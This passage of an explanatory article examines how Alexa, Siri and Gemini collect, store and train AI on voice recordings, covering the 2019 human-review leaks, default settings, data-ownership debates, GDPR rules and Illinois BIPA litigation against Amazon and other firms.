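# Who should control users' voice data, and whether data intermediaries can govern how AI is trained on it

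## How voice recordings are collected, kept and used to train AI

A voice assistant is software that answers spoken requests. Examples include Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri and Google's Gemini, which is replacing Google Assistant on phones and home speakers. To answer someone, the assistant has to process the sound of their voice. The company behind it may keep the recording or a transcript and use either to train artificial intelligence (AI). Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, using many examples, to bring its output closer to what the developer wants.

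Voice data includes recordings of speech, their transcripts and anything that software computes from them. People disagree about who should control it: companies, individual users, organisations acting on users' behalf, or communities or the public. The argument is hard to follow without some technical detail, because a single spoken request creates several kinds of data and companies handle each kind under different rules.

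### The path of one request

A wake word is the phrase that makes a device start sending or processing speech, such as "Alexa" on Amazon's Echo smart speaker. The Echo's microphone is on before anyone says the wake word, and software on the speaker compares incoming sound with the word's acoustic pattern. According to Amazon's *Alexa and Alexa Device FAQs*, the speaker stores and sends nothing until it finds a match. Amazon says elsewhere that owners can prevent this matching by pressing a button that cuts the microphone's power.

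Google's older Assistant processes sound in snippets a few seconds long, and Google states that the device does not send or save them unless it detects an activation. When it does, the recording may include a few seconds of sound from before the activation, to capture the whole request. The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) contains the same warning about Gemini. Google's servers can therefore receive speech from before the wake word.

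Once the Echo finds a match, it signals with a light or sound and streams audio to Amazon. A more powerful detector on the server checks for the wake word again and ends the stream if it doesn't find it. Otherwise, speech recognition software turns the recording into a transcript. Other software then works out what the speaker wants and looks up the forecast, and a synthetic voice reads out the answer. If the request goes to a "skill", an add-on from an outside developer, Amazon may pass on the transcript but not the recording.

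Apple does more of this work on the phone. Some Siri requests stay on the device, and its settings show whether they do. For other requests, the phone sends audio to Apple's servers, according to Apple's *Siri, Dictation & Privacy*. Siri AI, the rebuilt assistant that Apple (2026) announced in June, runs partly on the device and partly on servers Apple calls Private Cloud Compute. Apple promises that these servers store no personal data and that outside experts can verify this. Amazon, by contrast, has withdrawn an option for local processing. An Echo can still switch on a light while offline, but it sends Amazon the recording when it reconnects.

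The recording and transcript from the kitchen are now in the user's Alexa history. Amazon's staff or contractors may review them as part of what the company describes as an extremely small sample of all interactions. In Amazon's example, a reviewer notices that Alexa mistook a question about Austin for one about Boston. The recording and corrected transcript can then serve as a training example. The user can later delete both, but Amazon warns that it may keep using systems already trained on them. Deletion may also miss copies no longer linked to the account.

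### Accidental activation and other people's voices

A wake-word detector is a small model that scores how closely each stretch of sound resembles the wake word and activates the device when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more real requests but also more sounds that only resemble the wake word. Google lets owners of its speakers adjust this sensitivity. Amazon calls a mistaken activation a "false wake" and lists the name "Alex" and an "Alexa" spoken on television as typical causes.

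The second check on Amazon's servers limits the harm from false wakes, but some audio has already left the house by then, and the history that users can review includes these recordings. If Google's Gemini responds to a mistaken activation, it treats the input like any other. Depending on the user's settings, Google may then use the data to improve its models, including the technology meant to prevent such mistakes. It is hard to establish how often they happen. When Google updated follow-up conversations on its home speakers in 2026, its announcement included no false-activation rates or independent benchmark, as Gadget Hacks pointed out.

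Newer assistants rely less on the wake word. When a customer joins Alexa+, a version of Alexa built for longer conversations, Amazon turns on Follow Up Mode, which accepts further requests without the word "Alexa". Amazon acknowledges that the device may mistake a remark to someone else in the room for a request. Google's speakers also keep the microphone open briefly after some answers. In a note on a CNN report (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, pointed to a reporter who had let Siri listen to conversations for weeks.

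These practices matter most for people who never set up the device. A recording made in a kitchen can include the voice of a visitor, a child or someone on the other end of a phone call, but only the account holder has accepted the company's terms. Google has gone furthest to protect these people in its rules for Gemini for Home, the version of Gemini for speakers and displays. Under those rules, it does not train its models on recordings or transcripts from guests whom the system cannot identify. This depends on telling guests from residents, which Google does by recognising residents' voices. The rule is harder to apply when a visitor talks in the background while a resident asks for a recipe, because the request is the resident's. Otherwise, Google leaves the matter to the owner and asks them to warn others in the home that the microphone may stay on.

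### What there is to control

People who demand control over "voice data" may mean any of five things. The recording contains the most information, because it captures the words, the voice and any other sound in the room. The transcript contains only the words, and companies tend to use it more freely. Google, for instance, does not use audio recordings from its home devices for advertising, but it may use the text of requests to the older Assistant to choose which ads a person sees. Alexa users who choose not to save recordings may not realize that Amazon still keeps transcripts for 30 days after the last exchange in a chat.

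A voiceprint is a numerical description of a voice that software can use to recognise the speaker. Amazon's version, voice ID, lets Alexa greet members of a household by name. Amazon builds it from recordings, stores it on its servers, and deletes it if Alexa has not recognised the voice for 18 months. The law can also treat voiceprints separately from recordings. Illinois' Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA), for example, requires companies to get written consent before collecting a voiceprint.

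Software can also infer a speaker's health, mood or age from their voice. Subirana and Levinson (2022) assert in *The MIT Voice Name System* that models trained on recorded conversations could predict the onset of disease and assess emotional states or political intentions. They offer this claim as a reason for caution and do not test it. One of Google's bedside displays can already detect coughing and snoring. The sound never leaves the device, but Google learns that someone coughed or snored, and the display may attribute another person's cough to its owner. A rule that covered only recordings would not apply to this data.

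Users have the least control over the trained model, which is the last stage. The influence of one person's recordings is spread across the same parameters as everyone else's, so there is no separate file to delete.

### What voice data trains

The oldest use is speech recognition. Developers give a model recordings with correct transcripts and adjust it until it assigns those transcripts a high probability. The model does badly on kinds of speech missing from its training examples, which is why Amazon wants recordings from customers with different accents and dialects, in rooms with different acoustics. Transcripts without audio also help, because the model can learn from them which words tend to follow which. Apple says it may use the text of Siri requests to fine-tune speech recognition, among other things.

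Speaker recognition needs different training examples, with several recordings from each of many people, labelled by speaker. The model turns each recording into a list of numbers, and training makes lists from the same person more similar and lists from different people less similar. To check who is making a new request, the software compares the list from that recording with the stored voiceprint, often using the cosine of the angle between them, and accepts the speaker if the result is above a threshold. Amazon uses the recordings behind a customer's voice ID to recognise that customer and to improve Alexa's voice recognition in general.

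Speech synthesis models do the reverse of speech recognition, learning to produce sound from text. If the training data is varied enough, a model can imitate a particular speaker from a short sample. Users who opt in let Google use their recordings for purposes that include training generative AI models, which is broad enough to cover speech synthesis. Apple lists narrower purposes, including dictation, search and translation.

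Since 2025 the companies have rebuilt their assistants around large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In the simplest design, speech recognition software transcribes what the user says, the language model writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out. Other models take in sound directly, as a sequence of small coded units, so they have access to tone and hesitation that a transcript loses. A language model that works on text can learn from transcripts alone, so a privacy setting that keeps audio out of training but allows transcripts restricts the company less than it may appear to.

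### Default settings in late 2026

Google's arrangement is roughly the same. Its "Keep activity" setting controls whether Gemini saves chats and whether Google trains on them. Google (2025) said the setting, which then had another name, was on by default for adults. The anoni.net community's *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) found the same default on Google's help pages on 8 November 2026. While the setting is on, Google also saves audio to the account, but does not train on it unless the user agrees. The equivalent setting for Gemini for Home is Home History. According to Google's *Manage & delete your Gemini for Home activity*, the company saves activity for 18 months by default and trains on it while the setting is on.

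| Assistant, and date of the company's terms | Recordings | Transcripts | Training unless the user changes a setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa (undated) | Amazon keeps them until the user deletes them | Amazon keeps them until the user deletes them | On both |
| Siri (11 February 2026) | Apple does not store them | Apple keeps them for up to two years, reviewed samples longer | On transcripts |
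| Gemini apps (26 October 2026) | Google saves them for 18 months | Google saves them for 18 months, reviewed chats for up to three years | On transcripts |
| Gemini for Home (undated) | Google does not collect them | Google saves them for 18 months | On transcripts |

The entries for Alexa are partly inferred. Amazon lets customers choose to have recordings deleted automatically after 3 or 18 months and to limit their use for improving its services, which implies that it otherwise keeps and uses them. In 2019, Amazon explicitly told a US senator that it kept recordings and transcripts indefinitely unless the user deleted them, according to Ganti's *Alexa Keeps Your Recordings Indefinitely Unless Manually Deleted*.

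Apple (2025) committed to keeping no Siri audio without the user's consent. Its February 2026 terms let it keep transcripts without asking, under a random identifier that changes several times an hour. Those terms predate iOS 27, which brought Siri AI to the iPhone. At the launch event in June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, said users' requests are "never stored", according to Bloomberg Law's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*. It is therefore unclear whether the February rule on transcripts still applies to users of the new Siri.

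Since iOS 27, Apple has also asked users to opt in to training on their data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026). If they agree, Apple can keep their audio and transcripts for up to two years, and reviewed samples for longer, under its *Improve Siri and Dictation & Privacy* terms of 26 October 2026. Only Apple employees may listen to the audio.

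### Five decisions and four answers

Control over voice data involves five decisions, and one party could make one of them without controlling the others. The decision whether to record covers the wake word, follow-up listening and the treatment of bystanders. Deciding how long to keep the data is separate from deciding what to train with it. Google, for example, saves Gemini audio for 18 months but does not use it for training by default.

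Model exposure refers to where a user's request goes and what answers it. Companies mostly decide this now. When an Alexa customer doesn't name a skill, Amazon may send the request to several skills and launch the one it thinks best. Google says it uses Gemini data to learn, among other things, how to route questions to suitable models. The largest model behind Siri AI reportedly derives from a version of Gemini that Google licenses to Apple for about $1 billion a year, according to Scientific American's *Apple’s new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. Users may be getting more say. Before iOS 27 was released, The Next Web reported that the update would let them send Siri queries to a rival chatbot of their choice.

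Google trains Gemini models on users' chats, so those users may have contributed to part of what Apple's licence fee pays for, though nobody has shown how large a part. Users get a better assistant in return, and the main positions differ on whether that exchange is fair.

One position is that companies should make all five decisions, within the limits of ordinary privacy and consumer law, because they build the assistants and need the data to improve them. Another would give each user legal rights to refuse recording, delete data and forbid training. A third would hand those choices to a data intermediary, an organisation that stands between the people the data are about and those who want to use the data. The intermediary might be a data trust, whose trustees owe a legal duty to the beneficiaries. In their 2022 white paper, Subirana and Levinson proposed third-party organisations that would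 govern both how a person's voice data may be used in training and which models that person encounters. The last position treats voice data as a shared resource and holds that a language community or a public body should set the terms for its use.

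## The case for leaving control with the companies

The companies' first argument is that they need users' recordings to reduce their assistants' mistakes, because people differ a great deal in how they speak. In an interview that Amazon published with three members of its Alexa teams, Anne Toth pointed to customers who are not native speakers or who have speech impairments. Her colleague Manoj Sindhwani said recordings had helped Alexa learn to distinguish "Leicester" from "Chester". Alexa also had to learn how customers pronounce "Lil Nas X", since nobody asked for his songs when it launched in 2014. Sindhwani said older recordings help too, because customers ask about curling mostly during the Winter Olympics.

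The curling example supports storing recordings for years as well as collecting them. A developer could pay a few thousand people to read sentences aloud, and the recordings might cover many accents, but they would not include the names of next year's singers. Microsoft says people listen to recordings to produce "ground truth", a transcript of what the speaker really said, which engineers use to find the software's mistakes.

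Volunteers might not supply enough recordings. One person's recordings barely affect a model, and people get the improved assistant whether or not they contribute, so even a slight preference for privacy is a reason to opt out. Fortune (2019) explained how to opt out in Alexa's settings and added that progress would slow if too many readers did. The loss would probably be uneven. If speakers of one dialect opted out more often than others, recognition would get worse for everyone who spoke it, including those who shared their recordings. Collecting from everyone by default avoids that problem.

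The companies' best argument is that opting out would reduce accuracy, though neither Amazon nor Microsoft says by how much. Amazon's researchers also weaken this argument a little. In an interview, they describe reducing the need for customers' recordings by training on synthetic data and using large models built from open-source data. As those methods improve, Amazon has less need for any particular customer's voice.

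### One holder instead of many

The second argument for company control is that it makes one organisation responsible for the recordings. A company that holds every copy of a recording can restrict who opens it and can find it again when the user asks for deletion. Each additional organisation with a copy is another target for thieves and must also receive the deletion request. Regulators also know whom to pursue, as when the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Amazon in 2023 over children's Alexa recordings.

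An intermediary could avoid the security problem by managing permissions without holding the recordings, but the developer would still have to negotiate with each intermediary. If a project needed the agreement of 20 intermediaries, and each was 95% likely to agree independently of the others, the chance that all 20 would agree would be about 36% (0.95^20). *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* (1998), by the legal scholar Michael Heller, describes the general problem that a resource goes to waste when too many owners can each keep others out.

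Speech is a milder case than Heller's, because a developer can train a model without one group's recordings. But the model would then recognize that group's speech less accurately, and the developer would still have to track which conditions applied to which recordings. If an assistant has to learn a new singer's name within days, even a successful negotiation may take too long.

### Property rights in personal data

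The obvious alternative is to make people the owners of their data, but some of the best objections to this come from legal scholars who were not defending the companies. Pamela Samuelson, in *Privacy as Intellectual Property?* (2000), pointed out that property law generally favors free transfer, so someone who buys a chair can resell it to anyone. A person who lets a company use their data for one purpose usually doesn't want the company to pass it on for another, so ordinary property rights would not suit them. Jessica Litman, in *Information Privacy/Information Property* (2000), feared that property rights would legitimize the trade in personal data that people wanted to stop.

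In *No One Owns Data* (2018), Lothar Determann argued that US and European law does not recognise property in data as such and should not start, partly because exclusive rights in information would restrict speech and technical progress. He also stressed how many people can have an interest in the same data, such as a car's driver, passengers and manufacturer. A recording of a family dinner raises the same problem, since it contains several voices and perhaps a conversation about somebody who wasn't there. Splitting ownership would give each person a veto over the others, and giving it all to the account holder would let that person sell everyone else's words.

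These arguments are strong objections to ownership but much weaker support for company control. A person can have a right to delete a recording, or to forbid its use in training, without owning it. Samuelson herself wanted rules, modelled on trade-secret licensing, that would limit what a recipient could do with the data. To defend their control, the companies need a record of using it well.

### Human review in 2019

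In April 2019 Bloomberg reported that thousands of people working for Amazon, in places from Boston to Romania, were listening to Alexa recordings. They transcribed and annotated the recordings and fed the results back into the software, according to Privacy International's *Hey Alexa, what do Amazon workers know about me?*. Two weeks later Bloomberg added that team members with access to users' coordinates could look up those users' home addresses, as Price noted in *Amazon Workers Are Listening to What You Tell Alexa* (2019).

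In July, a reviewer leaked Dutch recordings from Google Assistant. Google acknowledged that contractors listened to some of what people told the Assistant, as Lerman reported in *Human workers can listen to Google Assistant recordings* (2019). Google said in *More information about our processes to safeguard speech data* that reviewers heard about 0.2% of recordings, with no user account attached. But the Belgian broadcaster VRT NWS had obtained more than 1,000 recordings, and the newspaper Udayavani wrote that some contained information identifying the speaker. Removing the account name does not make a recording anonymous if the speaker gives their name or address in it.

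Later that month the Guardian published an Apple whistleblower's account. Contractors checking Siri's answers had overheard medical information, drug deals and couples having sex, often in recordings that Siri had made by accident, according to Silicon Republic. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) explained that part of the contractors' job was to determine whether someone had really said "Hey, Siri" or another sound, such as a zip, had set it off. Reviewers who check for accidental activations will hear people who weren't talking to the device.

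Apple's share of reviewed requests was also below 0.2%. These services are so large that even a small share can be many recordings. Google Assistant had more than 500 million monthly users by 2020. If each made one voice request a month, 0.2% of those requests would be a million recordings.

The companies then changed course quickly. Apple stopped the reviews within days and apologised before the end of August. In *Improving Siri's privacy protections* (2019), it promised to stop keeping audio by default, to ask permission before using it, and to let only its own employees listen. It kept using transcripts, and iClarified's *Apple Posts New Support Document on Siri Privacy and Grading* (2019) reported that it would store these for up to six months even if the user had not opted in. Google also paused its reviews and apologised. In *Doing more to protect your privacy with the Assistant*, it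 said it would not review anyone's audio until they had confirmed the setting again. Microsoft stopped storing voice clips in October 2020 and then asked users to volunteer them.

Amazon instead made its opt-out clearer by stating in the settings that people might review recordings, according to a copy of a Verge article on the site techyes. Customers who did nothing stayed in the programme.

A defender of company control can fairly point out that Apple and Google changed their defaults within months, faster than most legislatures could have acted. But they did so after a leak and a whistleblower's disclosure, and the settings had done little to show users that strangers might be listening. Google later conceded that it had not made this easy enough to understand.

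The new defaults are also evidence against the argument from accuracy. Apple, Google and Microsoft all decided that they could keep improving speech recognition with audio from people who had agreed to share it. They may have accepted some loss in accuracy, and they still had transcripts from everyone else, but they evidently did not need access to audio by default.

### Changes to the terms since 2025

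Company control also lets a company withdraw a protection it has offered. Until 28 March 2025, some Echo owners could choose "Do Not Send Voice Recordings", which made the speaker process the sound itself instead of sending it to Amazon. Amazon ended the option because it was adding generative AI features that depend on processing in the cloud, and said that less than 0.03% of customers had used it, according to SecurityWeek's *Amazon Ends Little-Used Privacy Feature That Let Echo Users Opt Out*.

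That figure suggests that few people cared, but it is a share of Amazon's customers, and the option worked on only three Echo models, for US customers who had set the device to English. The share among people who were able to use the option could be far higher. Some of them did care, including one Echo owner quoted by WFTV who had "zero interest in the enhanced Alexa" and objected to losing the option for a service they didn't intend to use.

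Amazon moved the affected customers to a setting that deletes recordings after processing. This protects customers against later review, though they must now trust Amazon to delete audio that previously never left the house. They also lose voice ID, which doesn't work for customers who save no recordings, according to Amazon's *Alexa, Echo Devices, and Your Privacy*.

Amazon next changed what customers can do when they think it has broken its promises. On 14 August 2026 it brought back binding arbitration for US customers, so a private adjudicator decides most disputes instead of a court. It also barred class actions, in which many people sue together. Bensinger reported in *Amazon reinstates binding arbitration, bars class-action lawsuits* (2026) that the terms took effect the day Amazon emailed them and that customers accepted them by continuing to use its services. The terms cover Alexa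 because Amazon's *Alexa Terms of Use* (2026) apply the company's general conditions to disputes about the assistant.

Complaints about Alexa also led Amazon to drop arbitration originally. In 2021 the company faced about 75,000 arbitration claims from customers who said Alexa had recorded them without consent. Companies usually pay the filing fees, so the claims were expensive before anyone had ruled on them. The new terms make this tactic much harder to repeat. According to PPC Land (2026), once 25 or more coordinated claims on the same subject arrive within six months, an administrator groups them into batches, each with one arbitrator and one set of fees. If there are more than 2,500 claims, each batch must contain at least 500, so the 2021 claims would have made at most about 150 batches.

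Amazon defends arbitration as fast and cheap, promises to pay most of the cost and still allows customers to use small claims courts. Someone with a simple complaint may well do better this way. Arbitration is poorly suited to complaints about voice data, however, because the harm to any one person is usually small and hard to prove, while the same practice may affect millions. An award to one customer sets no precedent for the next, and the proceedings are normally private. The Alexa terms also cap Amazon's total liability at $50 unless the law requires otherwise, and Amazon can amend the terms at its sole discretion.

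A judge could still refuse to enforce the ban on class actions, as Claims Journal's *Amazon's New User Agreement Seeks to Curb Class-Action Suits* (2026) pointed out, though Bensinger noted that courts have generally sided with companies over such clauses. Regulators can also still act, but Amazon's customers now depend more on a regulator choosing to do so. For them, the claim that one holder is easier to hold to account has become weaker.

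### Whether settings amount to control

The companies can reply that customers rarely need to sue, because customers can decide what happens to their recordings. Amazon lets them look through and delete their history and opt out of manual review. Google offers similar controls on its My Activity page. These tools give users control only if they know about them and can find what they want to remove.

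Sharma and Mondal (2021) tested this with people's own data in *Understanding and Improving Usability of Data Dashboards for Simplified Privacy Control*. In September 2020 they recruited American adults who regularly used Google's assistant on Android phones. Participants answered a general survey, then used a browser extension to share the data Google had stored about them. Within a week they took a second survey, which software had built from a sample of their recordings and transcripts. Eighty people completed both parts.

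Nearly 79% of participants knew that Google collected and stored some data, but about 40% were unclear about what kind, and half had never heard of My Activity. Participants wanted to restrict Google's access to 121 of the 669 recordings they reviewed and 61 of the 358 transcripts, or 17.7% of the total. This could give the companies some support, since participants were content to let Google have more than four-fifths of the items they reviewed. But it would be hard for users to find the items they want to restrict. Google had stored 837.5 items about the median participant, who would have needed more than an hour to check them at five seconds each. Sorting the items by topic wouldn't help much, because participants were no more likely to restrict items from the categories the researchers had marked as possibly sensitive.

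Most participants found the dashboard easy to use, although long-standing users more often wanted help with it. Seeing even one sensitive item made people much keener to manage their data. In a survey, 80% said they were likely to do so, but their answers don't show what they later deleted. The sample was small and excluded anyone unwilling to share their assistant history with researchers, so it probably underrepresents the people who worry most about privacy.

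An earlier survey, *Privacy Attitudes of Smart Speaker Users* (Malkin et al., 2019), supports the same conclusion. It showed 116 owners of Amazon and Google speakers recordings from their own devices. Almost half hadn't known that the company stored their recordings permanently and that they could review them. Only a quarter had ever reviewed any, and very few had deleted one. Owners did not consider their own recordings especially sensitive, but they were more protective of recordings of children and guests, who have no access to the settings.

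Both surveys predate the current assistants, and the companies have since rewritten their settings. In October 2025, however, Alexa still could not change most of its privacy settings by voice. When Liu, Sahu and Chandrahasan (2025) asked it 32 questions about privacy for *Enhancing Transparency in AI Voice Assistants*, it could delete recordings on request, but it usually answered requests to change a setting by referring the user to an app or website.

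Companies could fix much of this without giving up control. Sharma and Mondal built software that picks out sensitive items for the user to check, and it scored above 95% on a measure combining the share of its picks that were right with the share of sensitive items it found. Better tools would help users with the choices they have, but the company would still decide which choices to offer. Before the 2019 leak, Google asked people setting up its assistant to turn on audio storage in order to use its "full functionality", according to NL Times' *Google listening in on Dutch conversations*. A user who agrees has made a choice, but Google has made refusing seem to mean losing features.

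### Processing speech on the device

The companies can make a stronger case by keeping recordings on the user's device than by offering privacy settings. If a phone turns speech into text itself and keeps the audio on the device, contractors can't listen to it, thieves can't take it from a server, and the user doesn't have to rely on a promise to delete it. Apple gave an example of this approach in 2019, saying that when someone asks Siri to read their messages aloud, the phone does so without sending the contents to Apple.

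This need not end training. In federated learning, each device trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends back only the changes to the model's numbers, which the company combines. Amazon lists federated learning among the methods it uses to rely less on manual review. Engineers still need some human transcripts, because they measure errors on recordings with a known correct answer, but volunteers could provide those recordings.

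Large language models make it much harder to process voice requests on the device. Umar Iqbal, a computer scientist quoted by WashU, said that speakers and phones lack the processing power to run the biggest models, which is why Amazon wants to handle requests in its cloud. He added that Apple is more selective about what it sends to the cloud. His comparison suggests that Amazon had other options in 2025, since a request to set a timer does not need the same model as an open-ended conversation, which may need a server.

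Even when the device does the transcription, it still has to send the text to the large model. A question about a lump or a divorce is as revealing in writing as it is aloud. Local speech recognition therefore protects the user's voice and any other sounds in the room, but the company still receives the content of the request.

Companies can also promise to delete the data their servers process. Amazon (2026) says that Bee, its range of wearable devices and phone attachments, processes audio in real time and then deletes it. But Bee turns conversations into summaries and reminders, so a record of what people said remains after the audio is deleted. Apple's similar promise for Private Cloud Compute is stronger because outsiders can check it. If those checks are thorough, they address much of the worry about storage, but they don't give users a say in which model answers a request.

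### What the companies would have to show

To win the argument about accuracy, the companies would have to show that collecting audio by default produces better recognition than relying on volunteers, and identify which speakers benefit. Apple, Google and Microsoft have used audio from volunteers for years, so they are well placed to measure the difference. If error rates for less common accents rose sharply when people had to opt in, that would be a serious reason to leave training turned on by default. If error rates barely changed, the companies would have to rely on arguments about convenience and the burden of negotiation.

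Even a large gain in accuracy would justify only training on many people's speech, not letting the same company also decide how long to keep recordings, which model answers a request, or what remedy a customer has when something goes wrong. For those decisions, the companies need to offer users a protection that they cannot later withdraw by email.

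## The case for giving each user rights over their recordings

If the law lets people refuse to have their recordings used to train AI, or have them erased, a company such as Amazon can't remove that right by changing its terms, though it can ask customers to sign it away. Advocates disagree about the basis for these rights, which matters in practice because a claim to privacy supports different demands from a claim to property or to wages.

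### Privacy, property and pay

The oldest argument for these rights is privacy. In *Privacy and Freedom* (1967), the legal scholar Alan Westin defined it as people's claim to decide for themselves when, how and to what extent others receive information about them. Voice recordings also involve a person's body and identity. When Ford's advertising agency hired a singer to imitate Bette Midler in a commercial, a US appeals court let Midler sue, reasoning in 1988 that a voice is "as distinctive and personal as a face". Lawyers for a group of Chicago broadcasters and narrators now argue something similar about voiceprints. In complaints quoted in *Tech giants sued over ‘stealing’ voices of well-known journalists, voice actors* (Meisel, 2026), they contend that a voice, unlike a stolen Social Security number, cannot be reissued. Under this argument, a person may refuse recording or training without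 proving harm, and may change their mind later.

Others want people to own their data. Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that a property right would make companies negotiate before they took personal data, instead of leaving people to sue afterwards. In 2019 the US senator John Kennedy introduced the Own Your Own Data Act, which would have made people the owners of what they generate online. An owner can refuse to share data, license it or sell it. But Samuelson objected that ordinary property law gives the seller no further say after a sale. Paul Schwartz tried to answer that objection in *Property, Privacy, and Personal Data* (2004) with a restricted kind of property, in which a buyer needs the person's permission before passing the data on or using it for something new. This restriction makes the property right look a lot like a privacy right that people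 can charge for.

The third ground is that producing data is labour. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra, Jaron Lanier, Glen Weyl and two colleagues, criticises technology companies for treating data as a free by-product of people's leisure when AI depends on people to produce it. The paper argues that companies should pay for data, partly because paid contributors would supply better data. On this view, an Alexa customer who repeats "Boston" after the device has heard "Austin" is doing a little unpaid work for Amazon. Some politicians have backed a looser version of the idea. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, proposed a "data dividend" in 2019, and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang started a campaign for one in 2020.

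Suppose an Alexa customer decides after three years that she doesn't want her recordings used in the next model. If her claim rests on privacy, she can insist that Amazon leave them out. If it rests on property, whether she can do so depends on what she has already sold. If it rests on labour, Amazon owes her for three years of recordings, but she can't take them back, just as a car worker can't reclaim a door he made. The labour argument is therefore a poor basis for giving users control, even if it is a good argument for paying them. It fits audiobook narrators better, because they made their recordings as paid work.

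Legislators in Europe and Illinois have mostly relied on privacy to justify giving people rights over their recordings. Neither the European nor the Illinois law gives anyone a right to be paid for training data.

### What European law gives a speaker

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018, covers any information about an identifiable person, including a recording or transcript that a company can link to an account. The company needs a lawful basis for each purpose for which it uses the data, such as the speaker's consent or a "legitimate interest" of the company that the speaker's own interests don't outweigh.

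An Alexa user in Lyon can ask Amazon for a copy of her recordings, and ask why it keeps them, for how long and who else receives them. Amazon normally has a month to reply. Her right to portability, which lets her take data to another service in a machine-readable format, is narrower. It covers only data that she provided and that the company processes on the basis of her consent or a contract. European regulators count her history of requests as data she provided, but not what the company has inferred from it, so the right wouldn't cover a guess about her age or mood.

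The rights to erasure and objection affect training more directly. A user can have her recordings erased once the company no longer needs them, or once she withdraws the consent it relied on. If the company relies on legitimate interest, she can object, and it must stop using them unless it can show compelling grounds that override hers. In 2025 an appeals court in Cologne let Meta train AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts under legitimate interest, partly because users could opt out. When a company can rely on legitimate interest, users have to find out about the training and act to stop it.

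The rules for voice assistants are stricter, at least on paper. They appear in *Guidelines 02/2021 on Virtual Voice Assistants*, from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators. A company can use a device's data without consent to answer the question someone asked, but it needs consent to use the data for anything else, including improving its software. It generally can't argue that training is part of its contract with the user. The GDPR requires a positive act for consent, so a training setting that is on by default would not satisfy the Board.

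The Board also criticised companies that keep recordings until the user deletes them, as Amazon does by default with Alexa. It told companies to delete accidental recordings unless they have a lawful basis for keeping them. Companies need explicit consent to use voiceprints to identify someone. The Board recommended creating and storing voiceprints on the device, but Amazon stores its voice IDs on its servers.

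The guidelines offer much less to someone who wants to undo training. When a user withdraws consent, the company must stop using her recordings in further training, but it may keep a model it has already trained on them. The Board warned that attackers can sometimes extract personal data from a model, and told companies to guard against this. In a 2024 opinion on AI models, the Board added that regulators may order a company to delete a model it developed unlawfully, but a user who wants this can only complain to the regulator.

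She would also struggle to get compensation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a claimant must show some damage, however slight, and not just a breach of the GDPR. It would be hard for her to show damage from a company training a speech model on her request for a recipe. European users therefore depend heavily on regulators, who can act quickly. After Google Assistant recordings leaked in 2019, Hamburg's regulator opened proceedings within weeks to stop Google's reviews of such recordings.

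### Written release and fixed damages in Illinois

BIPA covers far less than the GDPR, but companies pay far more when they break it. The 2008 Illinois act protects voiceprints, fingerprints, and scans of eyes, hands and faces, but not every recording of speech. Before collecting a voiceprint, a company must explain in writing that it is doing so, why, and for how long, and must get a written release. It must also publish a policy for keeping and destroying the data. A separate section forbids companies to sell or otherwise profit from a person's voiceprint and contains no exception for consent, so BIPA fits awkwardly with the idea of data as property.

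People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, or for their actual losses if those are higher. The Illinois Supreme Court held in 2019 that they don't have to show any injury beyond the violation itself.

In 2023 the same court held that each new scan of the same person was a separate violation. The defendant, the burger chain White Castle, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Legislatures can weaken a right too, though they have to do so publicly and by a vote. In 2024 Illinois legislators changed the law so that repeated collection from one person by the same method counts as one violation. The federal appeals court that covers Illinois applied the change to older cases in April 2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

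### The Alexa voiceprint case

*Wilcosky v. Amazon*, which began in 2019, is the most direct test of these rights for voice assistant users. The plaintiffs allege, and Amazon denies, that the company created voiceprints for its voice ID feature without the notice and release that BIPA requires.

To set up voice ID, a customer opens a screen in the Alexa app with an explanation that the feature lets Alexa learn and recognise their voice. The customer agrees to the terms of use, authorises "the creation, use, improvement, and storage of your voice ID", and then reads out several phrases. According to the plaintiffs, none of the screens mentions a voiceprint or biometric data. Amazon replies that customers gave written consent and that voice ID doesn't create a voiceprint as BIPA defines it.

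On 6 November 2025, Judge Franklin Valderrama let the case proceed for "all natural persons in Illinois for whom Amazon created a voiceprint" since June 2014. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Amazon had acknowledged that about 1.18 million Alexa users with Illinois billing addresses had enrolled by June 2023. Amazon would owe about $1.18 billion if each received $1,000, or about $5.9 billion if each received $5,000. A judge could award much less, because damages under BIPA are discretionary.

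Valderrama decided that the customers had enough in common to sue together, chiefly because Amazon had shown them all the same screens. He did not decide whether Amazon broke the law. Amazon had argued that the customers didn't need a class action, since each could claim thousands of dollars plus legal fees. But Valderrama thought hearing nearly 1.2 million claims one at a time would be inefficient. Amazon's arbitration terms of August 2026 now push new disputes toward individual claims.

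Amazon tried to appeal, but the appeals court refused in March 2026, according to Levine's *Amazon Alexa Voice ID BIPA Lawsuit* (2025, since updated). A first mediation had failed in February. By 7 October the parties had still not settled and had scheduled a second mediation for the 29th. After seven years, BIPA has given Alexa users serious leverage over Amazon but no ruling on whether the consent screen was good enough.

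### Nine suits over training

*Wilcosky* concerns a feature that recognises customers. In May 2026, a group of Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators used the same law to challenge AI training. They filed nine class actions in Chicago's federal court against Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. The plaintiffs include the retired television reporters Carol Marin and Phil Rogers, and the narrator Lindsay Dorcus.

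The plaintiffs allege that the companies trained voice models on recordings of their speech and extracted their voiceprints in the process, without asking. They don't base their claims on anything they said to an assistant. Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Sued by Journalists, Podcasters Over AI Biometric Claims* (2026) describes the recordings used to extract the voiceprints as publicly available.

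Loevy's *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) argues that Amazon knew about BIPA. Amazon sells voice-processing services to other businesses, and according to the complaint, its terms explicitly require those customers to comply with BIPA. Amazon's product documents also use the word "voiceprint". If this is right, Amazon could hardly claim it didn't know about the law, which would help the plaintiffs seek the higher damages for reckless or intentional violations.

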